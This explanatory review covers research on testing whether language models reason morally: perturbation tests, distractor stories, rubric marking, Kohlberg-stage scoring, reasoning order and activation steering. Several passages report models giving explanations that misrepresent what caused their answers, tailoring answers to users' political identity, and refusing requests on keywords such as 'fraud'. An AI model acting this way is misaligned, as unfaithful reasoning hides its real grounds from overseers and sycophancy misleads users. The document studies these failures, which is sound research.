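The best-known machine of this kind is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released in 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) described how they built it from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a large collection of people's moral judgements about everyday situations. Anyone could type a situation into a public demo and get back a short verdict, for example that the act was wrong or fine.

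*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy with mathematics to explain why agreement with people proves little. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would say that division always makes numbers smaller, because many people believe it. It would know a great deal about people but might know no mathematics. Similarly, Delphi's agreement with human judgements shows that it learned which verdicts people tend to give. The paper also cites a 2022 study in which language models scored above humans on ethics datasets but made basic moral errors that people rarely make. Rewording a case without changing its moral content could reverse the models' verdicts.

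Another test from 2022 asked models when it is acceptable to break a rule. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review from the philosopher Seth Lazar's laboratory, MINT Research, reports that the models relied heavily on literal rules and on particular words, with a correlation of 0.90 for some keywords. Such a model might refuse to help with a fraud because the request contains the word "fraud", and counting its correct verdicts would not reveal this.

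### The facsimile problem

LLMs have improved a great deal since then, and some observers think the question is nearly settled. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* suggests that the best systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and that the best way to see this is to ask one about any moral problem. But such a conversation is weak evidence, because it is difficult to tell from outputs whether a model reasons or reproduces the look of reasoning. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, call this the facsimile problem in their *Nature* article, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. OKdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish press account of the article, compares the problem to an exam in which a pupil gets the mark by copying a neighbour's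 right answer, and the examiner cannot tell from the paper alone.

Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that testers need questions that were not in the models' training text. That text includes the standard test cases and what experts wrote about them. Famous cases like the footbridge appear so often that a model can easily retain them and the usual commentary, even if it is too small to store all of its training text, as Gilestro calculated.

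Haas and colleagues identify two further difficulties. The first is that many considerations can bear on a single case, and only some of them are moral. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when it protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no moral difference. A competent model has to distinguish changes that matter morally from those that don't. The second is moral pluralism, since acceptable answers vary between cultures and between areas of life. May and his co-authors do not think a clever test can solve this, and they suggest it may take a global initiative to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

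AI models also differ from one another in their values. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, a 2026 set of 100 dilemmas in which users ask for ethically doubtful help. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would violate a duty, while Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. A test that treated either policy as correct would measure the models' values and reveal little about their competence.

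Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial tests, which are designed to expose a model that only imitates moral reasoning, and confirmatory tests, which are designed to find positive evidence that its answers depend on the right considerations. Both kinds can start from the same procedure. The tester takes a case, changes something morally irrelevant, then changes something relevant, and finally hides the relevant fact among others.

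### One case, three changes

Haas and colleagues propose a case for adversarial testing. A man cannot father a child, so his own father donates sperm and the man's wife conceives. Genetically, the child is the half-brother of the man who raises him. The case resembles incest, but it involves no sexual contact and need not involve deception or coercion. Training text probably contains few discussions of it, so a model that judges by resemblance might condemn it for the wrong reasons.

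*Moral evaluations*, a Stanford lecture by Moore and Gottlieb, gives a version of the case that can serve as the starting point. The father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone involved knows and consents. The tester asks the model how wrong this is on a scale from 0 to 10 and repeats the question many times, because an LLM can answer differently each time. The test is how the score responds to changes in the case, not what the starting score is. Some religious traditions reject sperm donation altogether, so a model that gives the case a 4 could be as competent as one that gives it a 0.

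The tester first makes a morally irrelevant change, such as moving the appointment from Monday to Tuesday, giving the family different names, rephrasing the story, or replacing the open question with a multiple-choice one. The score should stay about the same. If it moves, something other than the moral considerations is affecting the verdict, though they may still play a part. Haas and colleagues cite research in which even a change of format led models to give opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they had to answer briefly in their own words or choose from a list.

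Next, the tester changes something relevant. In Moore and Gottlieb's contrasting version, the father insists on having sex with his son's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. The score should rise sharply, but this version adds both sex and deception, so a rise would not show which one the model responded to. Changing only one detail at a time, which OKdiario reports that Haas and colleagues recommend, is more informative. The tester can keep the clinic and everything else the same, except that the husband now believes the donor is a stranger. A model that gives this version the same score as the original is not treating the deception as a reason. If it condemns both strongly, the likeness to incest may be driving its answers, and if it approves of both, it may be relying on the words "licensed clinic".

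In the last step, the tester hides the deception in a page-long letter from the wife. She writes about parking at the clinic, paint for the nursery and her father-in-law's retirement, mentions that he was the donor, and adds in passing that her husband keeps telling friends how grateful he is to a man he will never meet. The letter does not contain the words "lie" or "secret". The score should be about as high as it was when the deception was obvious. If it is lower, the tester can ask the model whether the husband knows who the donor is. If the model answers "no", it identified the fact but did not treat it as morally relevant. An answer of "yes" means it misread the letter, which is not a specifically moral failure. The tester should also try a letter of the same length in which the husband knows, to check whether length alone changes the score.

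Passing all three steps, especially on an unpublished case, would be much better evidence of moral competence than agreement with human verdicts. So far, different studies have tested different steps on different models.

### When an irrelevant story changes the verdict

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested a kind of irrelevant change that also affects people. Some psychologists and philosophers, known as situationists, hold that minor features of a situation strongly influence how people behave. In the experiments they cite, the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. To test whether similar distractions affect LLMs, Shaw and colleagues collected 30 short stories and 30 images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant story might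 describe a picnic and an unpleasant one a foul smell. The researchers left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because grief might reasonably excuse someone from an ordinary duty.

They put each story in front of a moral choice, joined to it by the word "Later". In the clear-cut choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run or ignore them, one option follows a common moral rule and the other breaks it. From the probabilities that the model gave to the two options, they calculated

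p(follow) / (p(follow) + p(break)),

and compared the result with and without a story.

In the most striking result, unpleasant stories lowered this figure by an average of more than 30 percentage points in clear-cut cases, compared with no story. That result comes from a single model, Llama 3.2 3B, which has only three billion parameters. Compared with a neutral story, the largest average drop in any model was a little over 10 points. Pleasant stories also made Llama less likely to follow the rules, so much of its decline seems to come from having any story before the case, whatever the mood. This is still a failure, but it is less like the effect of mood on people than the comparison with cinnamon rolls suggests.

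Mood had a clearer effect on Qwen3 4B, another small model, when it judged other people's everyday conduct. Unpleasant stories raised its probability of answering "It's wrong" by more than 15 percentage points compared with neutral ones. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four models, was mostly stable. Unpleasant stories made it significantly less likely to follow the rules in clear-cut cases, but they had no significant effect on its judgements of others or, compared with no story, on its choices in harder dilemmas. Shaw and colleagues tested two models with images, which had much weaker effects than stories.

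Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to it. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one written response, Qwen3 4B used an earlier story about an untidy roommate to infer the user's mood and what the user would probably do. It seems to have been predicting behaviour instead of judging which action to choose. Shaw and colleagues suggest that stories of bad experiences often serve as excuses for bad conduct in training text. If so, a model that has learned to continue such text would become less moral after an unpleasant story.

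They also accept that what counts as irrelevant is a matter of judgement, and they did not give the same stories to people. If the situationists are right, many people would fail too. The result is therefore a reason not to trust a small model's verdicts, but it does not show that the model is worse than a person at ignoring what is irrelevant.

### When the change ought to matter

A model could pass every test of this kind by always giving the same answer. MINT Research describes a 2024 study of 20 LLMs on dilemmas in which both options were defensible. The models chose truth over loyalty about 93% of the time, and their preferences stayed rigid even when the researchers specified bad consequences, which might matter morally. Yet even the best models gave the same answer across different wordings of a dilemma only 60–80% of the time, although the wording made no moral difference.

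Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, examined how 22 models respond to morally significant changes in a dilemma. They give the example of a law-abiding person who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but might do it for their own child. They started with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule and changed them in up to three ways. One change spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another described the victim's suffering vividly, and the third replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member.

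They put each version to a model 60 times, using three question formats, both orders of the options and ten repetitions. They then measured

shift = p(break the rule | changed case) − p(break the rule | original case).

If a model breaks the rule in 20% of runs on the original case and 32% on the changed one, the shift is 0.12. The runs include every format and order, so a model's sensitivity to those irrelevant features is less likely to be mistaken for moral sensitivity. Most shifts were between 0.05 and 0.15, towards breaking the rule. Models that strictly followed the rules in the original cases shifted about as much as the others.

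Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. People's answers shifted most when the victim was someone close (0.12) and least when the benefits were explicit (0.08), while most models' answers shifted most when the benefits were explicit. Models that agreed with people on the original cases did not necessarily shift their answers in the same scenarios as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on half of the originals, but its shifts for close relationships correlated only weakly with theirs (0.09). OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, an older and much smaller model, agreed on 35% of the originals, yet its shifts for vivid suffering had a correlation of 0.61 with people's. These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 20 scenarios, but they are another reason not to infer much from a model giving the same verdicts as people.

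A shift in this study is less clearly a success. Sauter and Schirmer kept the physical outcomes the same, so a vivid description adds feeling but no harm, and whether that should change a verdict is debatable. Philosophers also disagree about family. A strict utilitarian would say that a stranger's child matters as much as one's own, while many moral traditions hold that parents have special duties. People's answers show what influences their judgements, not necessarily what should. This is the problem of pluralism again, and it affects any test that depends on a morally relevant change. Testers can reduce it by using changes that almost everyone accepts as relevant, such as whether someone consented or how many people would be hurt.

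### When nobody points out what matters

Kilov and colleagues argue that the usual test cases don't require the hardest part of the task, which is picking out what matters from unfiltered information. They call this ability moral sensitivity. Someone who finds an injured person in the street notices the injury and ignores the day of the week and the colour of the person's coat. In a test case, the writer has already removed such irrelevant details, used words such as "steal" and "lie" that show what is at stake, and added a question at the end that makes it clear a decision is needed.

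They divided moral competence into five tasks:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a situation
- judging how important each feature is
- giving reasons why the features matter
- combining the reasons into an overall judgement
- recognising what further information would help

In their first experiment, members of the public and six LLMs, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did these tasks for 12 cases from published datasets. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and said which "participant" had done better at each task. Kilov and colleagues used these choices to estimate a score β for each model relative to the public. A positive β means that assessors tended to prefer the model's answers. The formula that developers use to fit a reward model converts β into the probability that an assessor prefers the model's answer.

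No LLM did significantly worse than the public on any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. GPT-4o's score for identifying relevant features was 0.33, which means assessors would prefer its answer about 58% of the time.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 cases from an unpublished collection of everyday stories, removed morally loaded language and placed the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time, three of the six models were significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (β = −0.35), Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.21) and DeepSeek V3 (−0.14). Claude and Gemini were also worse at judging how important those features were. But no model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better than the public at recognising missing information.

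This pattern would be expected if models can discuss a moral consideration competently once they or someone else has found it. However, the reversal is smaller than it sounds, because a score of −0.35 means that assessors would still prefer Claude's answer about 41% of the time, and GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the public. The new cases were also unpublished, had more clutter and used more neutral language than the old ones. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models did worse on the new cases because the relevant facts were hard to spot or because they had seen the earlier cases in training.

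For each case, Kilov and colleagues compared the models with the best answer from several members of the public, rather than a typical one. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second less damning. Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and they did no better than the public. Perhaps ordinary people are as good at these tasks as philosophers, or perhaps the assessors, who were not experts, could not recognise better moral reasoning. If the assessors could not recognise it, their preferences are a poor measure of the models too.

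All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones would do. The criticism of test design is less dated. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar still object that evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgements.

### Marking the reasoning instead of the verdict

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) specifies in advance what a good analysis of each case should contain, instead of relying on assessors' preferences. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018. They cover identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, explaining how the considerations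 interact, giving useful guidance and avoiding harmful advice.

Each criterion has a weight between −3 and +3. An answer scores 100 if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight, and 0 if it does the opposite. Another LLM, GPT-oss-120b, marks the answers because people would take a long time to check so many criteria. Chiu and colleagues compared its marks with those of human experts using F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed and mistaken matches. GPT-oss-120b scored 76 out of 100 on the group of answers where it did worst, almost as well as the best judge they tried, which cost about 80 times as much.

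The criteria allow for more than one defensible conclusion. To check this, Chiu and colleagues asked two groups of experts to write good analyses of 30 dilemmas, with the second group arguing for the opposite conclusions. The groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, which suggests that the marking does not favour one side. This approach handles disagreement about verdicts better than a single correct answer would. It does less to account for cultural differences, since 83% of the people who wrote the criteria came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

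According to MINT Research, models averaged 77.5% on the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% on those about logical reasoning. Chiu and colleagues also found that neither a model's size nor its performance on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks predicted its performance on theirs. Training seems to have taught the models to avoid offensive or dangerous advice more effectively than it taught them to weigh one consideration against another.

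### Do low marks mean bad reasoning?

Lazar, who helped design the experiments with buried features, has since argued that this reading is too pessimistic. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) point out that the philosophers and the models had done different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis should consider, while the models wrote a single analysis, which could reasonably leave some of those things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write their own lists, called rubrics, for 100 of the dilemmas. They used the same LLM judge to decide how much of each human rubric the model's rubric captured.

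| Model | Share of human rubric captured by the model's rubric (%) | Score for the model's open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The three leading models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the human content, well above their scores of 68 to 72 for open-ended answers. The models also found considerations that the philosophers had missed. In 100 cases chosen because the human rubrics seemed to have the most unique content, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 instances of a criterion that only a model included and 2,542 of one that only the human included, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. But 2,559 of the models' extra criteria concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as suggesting actionable steps, and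 Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of these may not be moral considerations. Excluding that category from both sides lowers the ratio to about 1.6 to 1.

Zhu and Lazar also found fault with the human rubrics. Under the *MoReBench* instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include and should not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 rewrote the human criteria that it judged to break this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the new versions. This process changed 44% of the criteria. When Zhu and Lazar marked the original answers again with the revised criteria, the average score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Almost all of the increase came from the changed criteria.

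The experts' own good analyses scored only 53 to 55 out of 100 under the same marking scheme, so a score of 70 does not prove that a model reasons badly. The comparison is rough because the experts' analyses covered only 30 cases and were about 500 words each, but it suggests that even a careful human answer will miss many of the criteria.

The rubric results are weaker evidence that the models reason well. The small models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, captured 81% to 86% of the human rubrics, and Llama 3.1 8B captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on open-ended answers, every leading model scored more than 9 points above every small one. Rubric writing therefore hides a difference that appears when models have to build an analysis. Zhu and Lazar say that writing a rubric demonstrates what a model knows, while an open-ended answer shows whether it can organise that knowledge.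 A long rubric can also match human criteria without much thought about the case, since "considers everyone affected" belongs in the rubric for almost any dilemma. Researchers could check for this by marking a model's rubric against the human rubric for a different case to see how much it still captured.

A model can apparently list most of what matters in a moral case and still change its answer because of something irrelevant. In Zhu and Lazar's study, Llama 3.2 3B captured 81.2% of the considerations that philosophers thought important. In the study by Shaw and colleagues, a story about something unpleasant and irrelevant made the same model more than 30 percentage points less likely to choose the plainly right action.

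The higher scores after the criteria were rewritten are also ambiguous. Zhu and Lazar are right that some of the human criteria combined several requirements. But a more general criterion is usually easier to meet, so scores would probably have risen even if the original wording had been reasonable. After the changes, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either small models reason about as well as large ones, or the new criteria cover points that nearly every answer mentions. The second seems more likely, because Gemma was also among the models whose verdicts changed after an irrelevant story.

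LLMs also did most of the judging. GPT-oss-120b decided whether a model's rubric captured a human criterion. Chiu and colleagues had checked its marking of written analyses, but matching one list against another is a different task. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revised the criteria that Zhu and Lazar then used to mark both models' answers. Their scores rose by 19.6 and 17.3 points, close to the average of 18.4, so there is no sign that the revisions favoured their own answers. The two models could still share a preference for certain phrasing with other LLMs. To rule that out, human philosophers would need to review the rewritten criteria without knowing who wrote which version.

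Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas and accept that a model could do well on them and still fail when it has to identify for itself what matters. They also say their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons. To get closer to an answer, a tester could combine the two methods by asking a model to list the considerations in a case, removing one it identified as decisive, and checking whether the verdict changes.

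## Testing whether the stated reasons produce the choice

Suppose a hospital asks an LLM which of two patients should get the last intensive-care bed. It picks the younger one and explains that she is more likely to survive. That may be a good reason, but it may not have affected the choice. The model could have favoured her for her age and then produced the kind of justification that doctors give. The explanation alone cannot show which happened, because feedback training rewards justifications that raters find convincing, whether or not they describe what determined the choice.

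Researchers have tried three ways of testing whether a model's stated reasons produce its choice. They have checked whether its verdicts on specific cases follow the principles it states, compared the reasons it writes before a verdict with those it writes afterwards, and changed something inside the model to see whether the answer changes.

### Do verdicts follow stated principles?

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues made an early attempt at this in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024). They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now long superseded, two questionnaires based on moral foundations theory. One asks about abstract values, such as how much it matters, when judging right and wrong, whether someone acted unfairly. The other describes 68 specific violations, such as an athlete taking a shortcut to win a marathon, and asks how wrong each one is. By their definition, someone who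 says fairness matters a great deal but sees nothing wrong with the athlete's shortcut is a hypocrite.

Each model completed both questionnaires in a single conversation, and this was repeated 200 times. Within each questionnaire, the models' answers were roughly as consistent as people's, although Claude was less consistent than people on the abstract one. Answers to one questionnaire had almost no relationship to answers to the other. In an earlier study of people, abstract values explained between 17% and 38% of the variation in how harshly participants judged each kind of violation. For the models, they never explained more than about 10%, and the value that predicted the ratings usually didn't match the kind of violation being judged. Claude's answers about purity, for example, predicted its ratings of every kind of violation, including cheating.

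MINT Research takes this as evidence that models cannot carry a principle from one context to another, but it could also result from Nunes and colleagues treating each run of a model as a separate person. People differ in their values, so those who care more about fairness can also be the ones who condemn cheating more. In contrast, 200 runs of one model share the same weights and differ mainly because the model samples its words at random. If a model rated fairness near the top of the scale and condemned the athlete in every run, it would be coherent, yet the small random differences in its first answer would predict nothing about its second. Nunes and colleagues accept that the analogy with human participants is imperfect, but defend it because people meet chatbots as separate conversations. That is true, but it does not make correlation across runs a good test of coherence. It would be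 more informative to check whether the violations a model judges most harshly fall under the values it ranks highest, or to look for the correlation across many different models.

### Lofty reasons and ordinary choices

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, avoided this problem by comparing the reason and the choice within the same response. They classified the reasons using Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral reasoning. Kohlberg asked children and adults about dilemmas such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that would save his dying wife but that he cannot afford. He was more interested in their reasons than in their answers. At stages 1 and 2, people think about punishment and their own advantage, so they might say that Heinz would go to prison. At stages 3 and 4, they appeal to what others expect of a good husband, or to the law. At stages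 5 and 6, which Kohlberg called post-conventional, they appeal to principles that laws should serve, such as a right to life that outweighs property.

The researchers put six dilemmas, including Heinz's and the trolley problem, to 13 LLMs. They asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, or the answer a moral philosopher would give, and collected more than 600 responses. Another LLM then assigned each response to a stage.

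| Stage | Main concern | LLM responses | Kasat and colleagues' figure for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | Rules and social order | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | Abstract principles | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | Universal ethics | 31% | about 5% |

Model size made little difference. Ministral 8B, the smallest model, averaged 5.17, and the averages for all the models ranged from 5.00 to 6.00. The choice of dilemma and the wording of the request also had little effect. Kasat and colleagues call this moral ventriloquism. They argue that feedback training has taught the models to talk like mature moral reasoners without giving them whatever normally produces such talk.

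They also found that most models' choices matched their reasons fairly well. But some, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to give stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. For example, a model might write that human life is the supreme value but choose not to steal the drug because theft is illegal. The mismatch was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, two large models trained to reason at length.

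How much this proves depends partly on Kohlberg's scale, which psychologists have disputed for decades. Carol Gilligan objected that it ranks impartial principle above care for particular people. The scale is also hard to apply to choices. Kohlberg scored reasons because people at any stage can choose either side of a dilemma. Someone who believes in a right to life may still refuse to steal, on the principle that nobody should exempt himself from laws that protect everyone. A high-stage reason is therefore inconsistent with a supposedly low-stage choice only if the stated principle rules that choice out, which can't be determined from a stage number.

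The argument from development is weaker still. Kasat and colleagues expected a model that really reasoned to move up the stages as it got larger, and to end up near stage 4 like most adults. But models learn from the writing of adults, including philosophers, so they have no obvious reason to pass through a child's fear of punishment. The paper also overstates the result by calling the responses to different dilemmas logically indistinguishable. Two answers can both reach stage 5 and have little else in common, one defending a patient's right to the truth and the other a starving man's right to eat. The human percentages are also rough, and they rest partly on a survey about self-driving cars that did not measure Kohlberg's stages.

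The scoring is also open to doubt. Three LLM judges produced similar averages, between 5.35 and 5.47, but all three had been through the kind of training that supposedly instils the rhetoric, and no human raters checked their scores. The judges were also less confident about responses at stages 3 and 4 than about those at 5 and 6. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge a further circularity, because feedback training rewards much the same talk of rights and principles that Kohlberg describes in his top stages. As a partial control, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, which had less of this training and used a sparser moral vocabulary. But its average stage was 5.33, higher than six other models in the study, including GPT-4o.

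Despite these objections, if an 8-billion-parameter model and a frontier model both use the language of universal principle about nearly everything, that language is not evidence of competence. It is still unclear whether the principles govern the models' choices.

Older results from the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire based on Kohlberg's work, also call for caution. MINT Research reports a 2024 study in which GPT-4 scored about as well as graduate students in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, while ChatGPT and Llama 2 scored no better in Hindi than random answers would. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, treats this kind of drop as a sign that models match the form of a good answer rather than reason from principle. The drop might also mean that the models read Hindi badly, which would lower the score of even a person who reasons from principle.

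### Reasons written before and after the verdict

A model's stated reasons can only have produced its choice if they came before it. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) therefore had models answer in both orders, reasoning first and then deciding, or deciding first and then explaining. They wrote 640 versions of a case in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must decide which of two groups to save. The groups had between one and five members and varied in age, gender, fitness and social status.

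Another LLM sorted the reasons into 16 types. Half were consequentialist, meaning that they appealed to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved or what a survivor would contribute to society. The other half were deontological, such as treating everyone equally, protecting the vulnerable or obeying the law. Samway and colleagues then calculated

gap = share of consequentialist reasons − share of deontological reasons.

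The average gap was 0.05 when the models reasoned first and 0.23 when they explained afterwards, meaning that about 53% of the reasons were consequentialist before the verdict and about 62% after it. On average, then, the earlier reasoning was nearly balanced and leaned slightly consequentialist. Samway and colleagues describe it as favouring deontological principles, but it did so only in comparison with the later explanations.

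The models' choices, as well as their reasons, depended on whether they chose or reasoned first. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), they averaged 0.64 when they chose first and 0.79 when they reasoned first. Because the models were often defending different choices, the difference in reasons does not show that they chose on one set of grounds and defended the choice on another. Samway and colleagues suspect that a model forced to choose at once relies on associations with types of people, then cites a benefit to justify the result. For example, it might save one doctor over five criminals and explain that the doctor will go on to save lives. That is plausible, but a cleaner test would use only the cases in which both orders led to the same choice, so that a difference in the reasons could not come from a difference in the choice being defended.

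Reasoning before choosing made the models' written reasons less consequentialist, but it also made the models more likely to save the larger group. These results seem contradictory because of how the reasons are labelled. "Every life counts equally" is labelled deontological in this scheme, but anyone who takes it seriously when choosing between one person and five will probably count lives. Models that cited equality more often also saved the larger group more often.

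Across the models, reasons written before the choice were also much more closely related to it than reasons written afterwards. This would be expected if earlier reasoning contributes to the decision and later explanations mostly rationalize it. Samway and colleagues caution that the correlation does not establish a cause.

They also compared six models trained to deliberate at length with similar models that lacked this training. In five of the six pairs, the deliberating model used more consequentialist reasons, and in all six it was more likely to save the larger group. The clearest case was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose gap rose from −0.08 to 0.26 and whose tendency to save the larger group rose from 0.58 to 0.87 after training on DeepSeek R1's output. Developers now train most leading models to deliberate this way, so the contrast between principled reasoning before a verdict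 and outcome-based excuses after it may already be out of date.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Writing out its reasoning first evidently changes what a model chooses, though not always for the better. MINT Research cites a 2023 study in which step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on a standard set of moral questions by 4%. Even when the written reasoning influences a decision, it may not accurately explain it. The intensive-care model might write three paragraphs about survival rates that make it more likely to choose one patient, but never mention a detail that had a greater effect on its choice.

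The usual way to detect an unstated reason is to add a cue to the case. If two patients need one bed, the tester adds a line saying that one of them is a major donor to the hospital, and runs the case many times with and without it. If the donor gets the bed more often with the line, the donation affected the choice. If the written reasoning mentions only survival rates, it has left out something that affected the choice.

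Kasat and colleagues cite two studies of whether models' explanations reflect how they reach their answers, neither specifically about moral questions. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that models' step-by-step explanations could systematically misrepresent what caused their answers. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that even models trained to deliberate, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, routinely gave reasoning that did not reflect how they reached their answers. Those two models date from early 2025, so the rate in current systems may be quite different. Still, given these findings, researchers cannot treat a transcript of a model's deliberation as a record of what caused its answer.

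The reasons a model states may have affected its choice even when a planted cue shows that it omitted another influence. A tester can check those reasons by editing them. If the model has written that patient A is more likely to survive, the tester changes the sentence to say that patient B is, and lets the model continue from there. A switch to B would suggest that the sentence affected the choice. If the model still chooses A and gives a new reason, the survival rates probably did not decide the case.

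### Justifications made to order

A model can also write a justification for a verdict it never reached. In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2022) gave models of the GPT-3 generation a situation, a political identity and a verdict, and had them supply the reasons. Every situation appeared with both verdicts, so the models had to explain why an act was moral in one prompt and immoral in another. Simmons then counted words associated with each moral foundation. He expected models to use more words about care and fairness when given a liberal identity, and more about loyalty, authority and sanctity when given a conservative one, as surveys of Americans suggest. Of 60 comparisons, 49 went in the expected direction, and the 11 exceptions were all smaller than one percentage point.

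The experiment showed that, even in 2022, a model could write a fluent moral justification in a recognisable political voice without settling on a verdict of its own. Later papers sometimes cite it as evidence that models fit their moral reasons to the politics of the person they are talking to. It did not quite show that, because the prompt dictated both the political identity and the conclusion.

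Models also don't always impersonate political groups consistently. *Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) gave open models political personas and had them answer the moral foundations questionnaire repeatedly, and the answers varied a great deal between repetitions. A model may pick up a group's vocabulary without any stable version of the group's values.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) bears more directly on the question about users. The study varied separately whether users gave their political identity and whether they stated an opinion. A model can agree with a stated opinion by echoing it, but to adapt to a political label alone, it has to infer what such a person would think and shift its answer towards that. The study concludes that a model's political stance is not a fixed trait and that users who disclose their politics may get answers shaped by a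 stereotype. It measured political positions, not the reasons given for moral verdicts, so the two findings still need to be connected. If a model gave a liberal and a conservative the same verdict but different reasons, at least one of them would have grounds to question whether the stated reasons had produced the verdict.

### Changing the model from the inside

All of this evidence comes from what models write. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied what happens inside a model between reading a text and answering. As a model reads, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Yu and colleagues asked whether these activations differ from one moral foundation to another, and whether altering them would change the model's answers.

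They assembled about 200 short scenarios for each of the five original foundations, along with a control set about breaches of mere convention. They ran the scenarios through 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token. For care, the calculation was in essence

v = average activation for care scenarios − average activation for the other scenarios.

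The result, v, is a direction in the space of activations. Moving along it shifts the model from the state it is typically in after processing text about something else towards its state after text about cruelty or suffering. To check that v was not specific to their own scenarios, Yu and colleagues measured how far along each direction Reddit posts lay, using posts that people had already labelled by foundation. In all seven models that had only been pretrained, and for all five foundations, the labelled posts scored higher than the comparison posts. The separation was sometimes slight, as they report only that a labelled post would outscore a comparison post more than 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

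The intervention came next. While a model answered a questionnaire about its moral values, they added some amount of the direction to its activations h:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α should make the model rate that foundation as more important, and a negative α as less important. This happened in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, with ratings changing almost linearly with α. Modest values of α left the models' general knowledge intact. The directions for loyalty, authority and sanctity were also linked to more conservative answers about politics, as psychologists would predict.

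Yu and colleagues also broke the activations of some models into simpler components. In one Llama model, care divided into separate components for physical suffering and emotional distress. In 17 of 20 combinations, steering with only ten such components per foundation worked at least as well as steering with the whole direction.

This is better evidence than any transcript that something inside the models corresponds to moral concepts and can affect what they say. It also bears on the ventriloquism hypothesis, because the directions were already there after pretraining, before any rater had rewarded a high-minded answer. Later training strengthened them in some model families and weakened them in others. Feedback may well teach a model its lofty tone, as Kasat and colleagues suspect, but the underlying distinctions do not seem to come from it.

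The experiment by Yu and colleagues does not fully support their further claim that such models do more than mimic moral language. They chose the layer for each intervention by how well it responded, so 68 out of 70 describes results at the most responsive layer in each model. The experiment measured questionnaire ratings, and a model whose activations have been moved towards suffering might endorse statements about suffering simply because the intervention made the topic more prominent. No model had to choose between two patients. The experiment also shows that a direction can change a model's answer, but not that the model relies on that direction without intervention.

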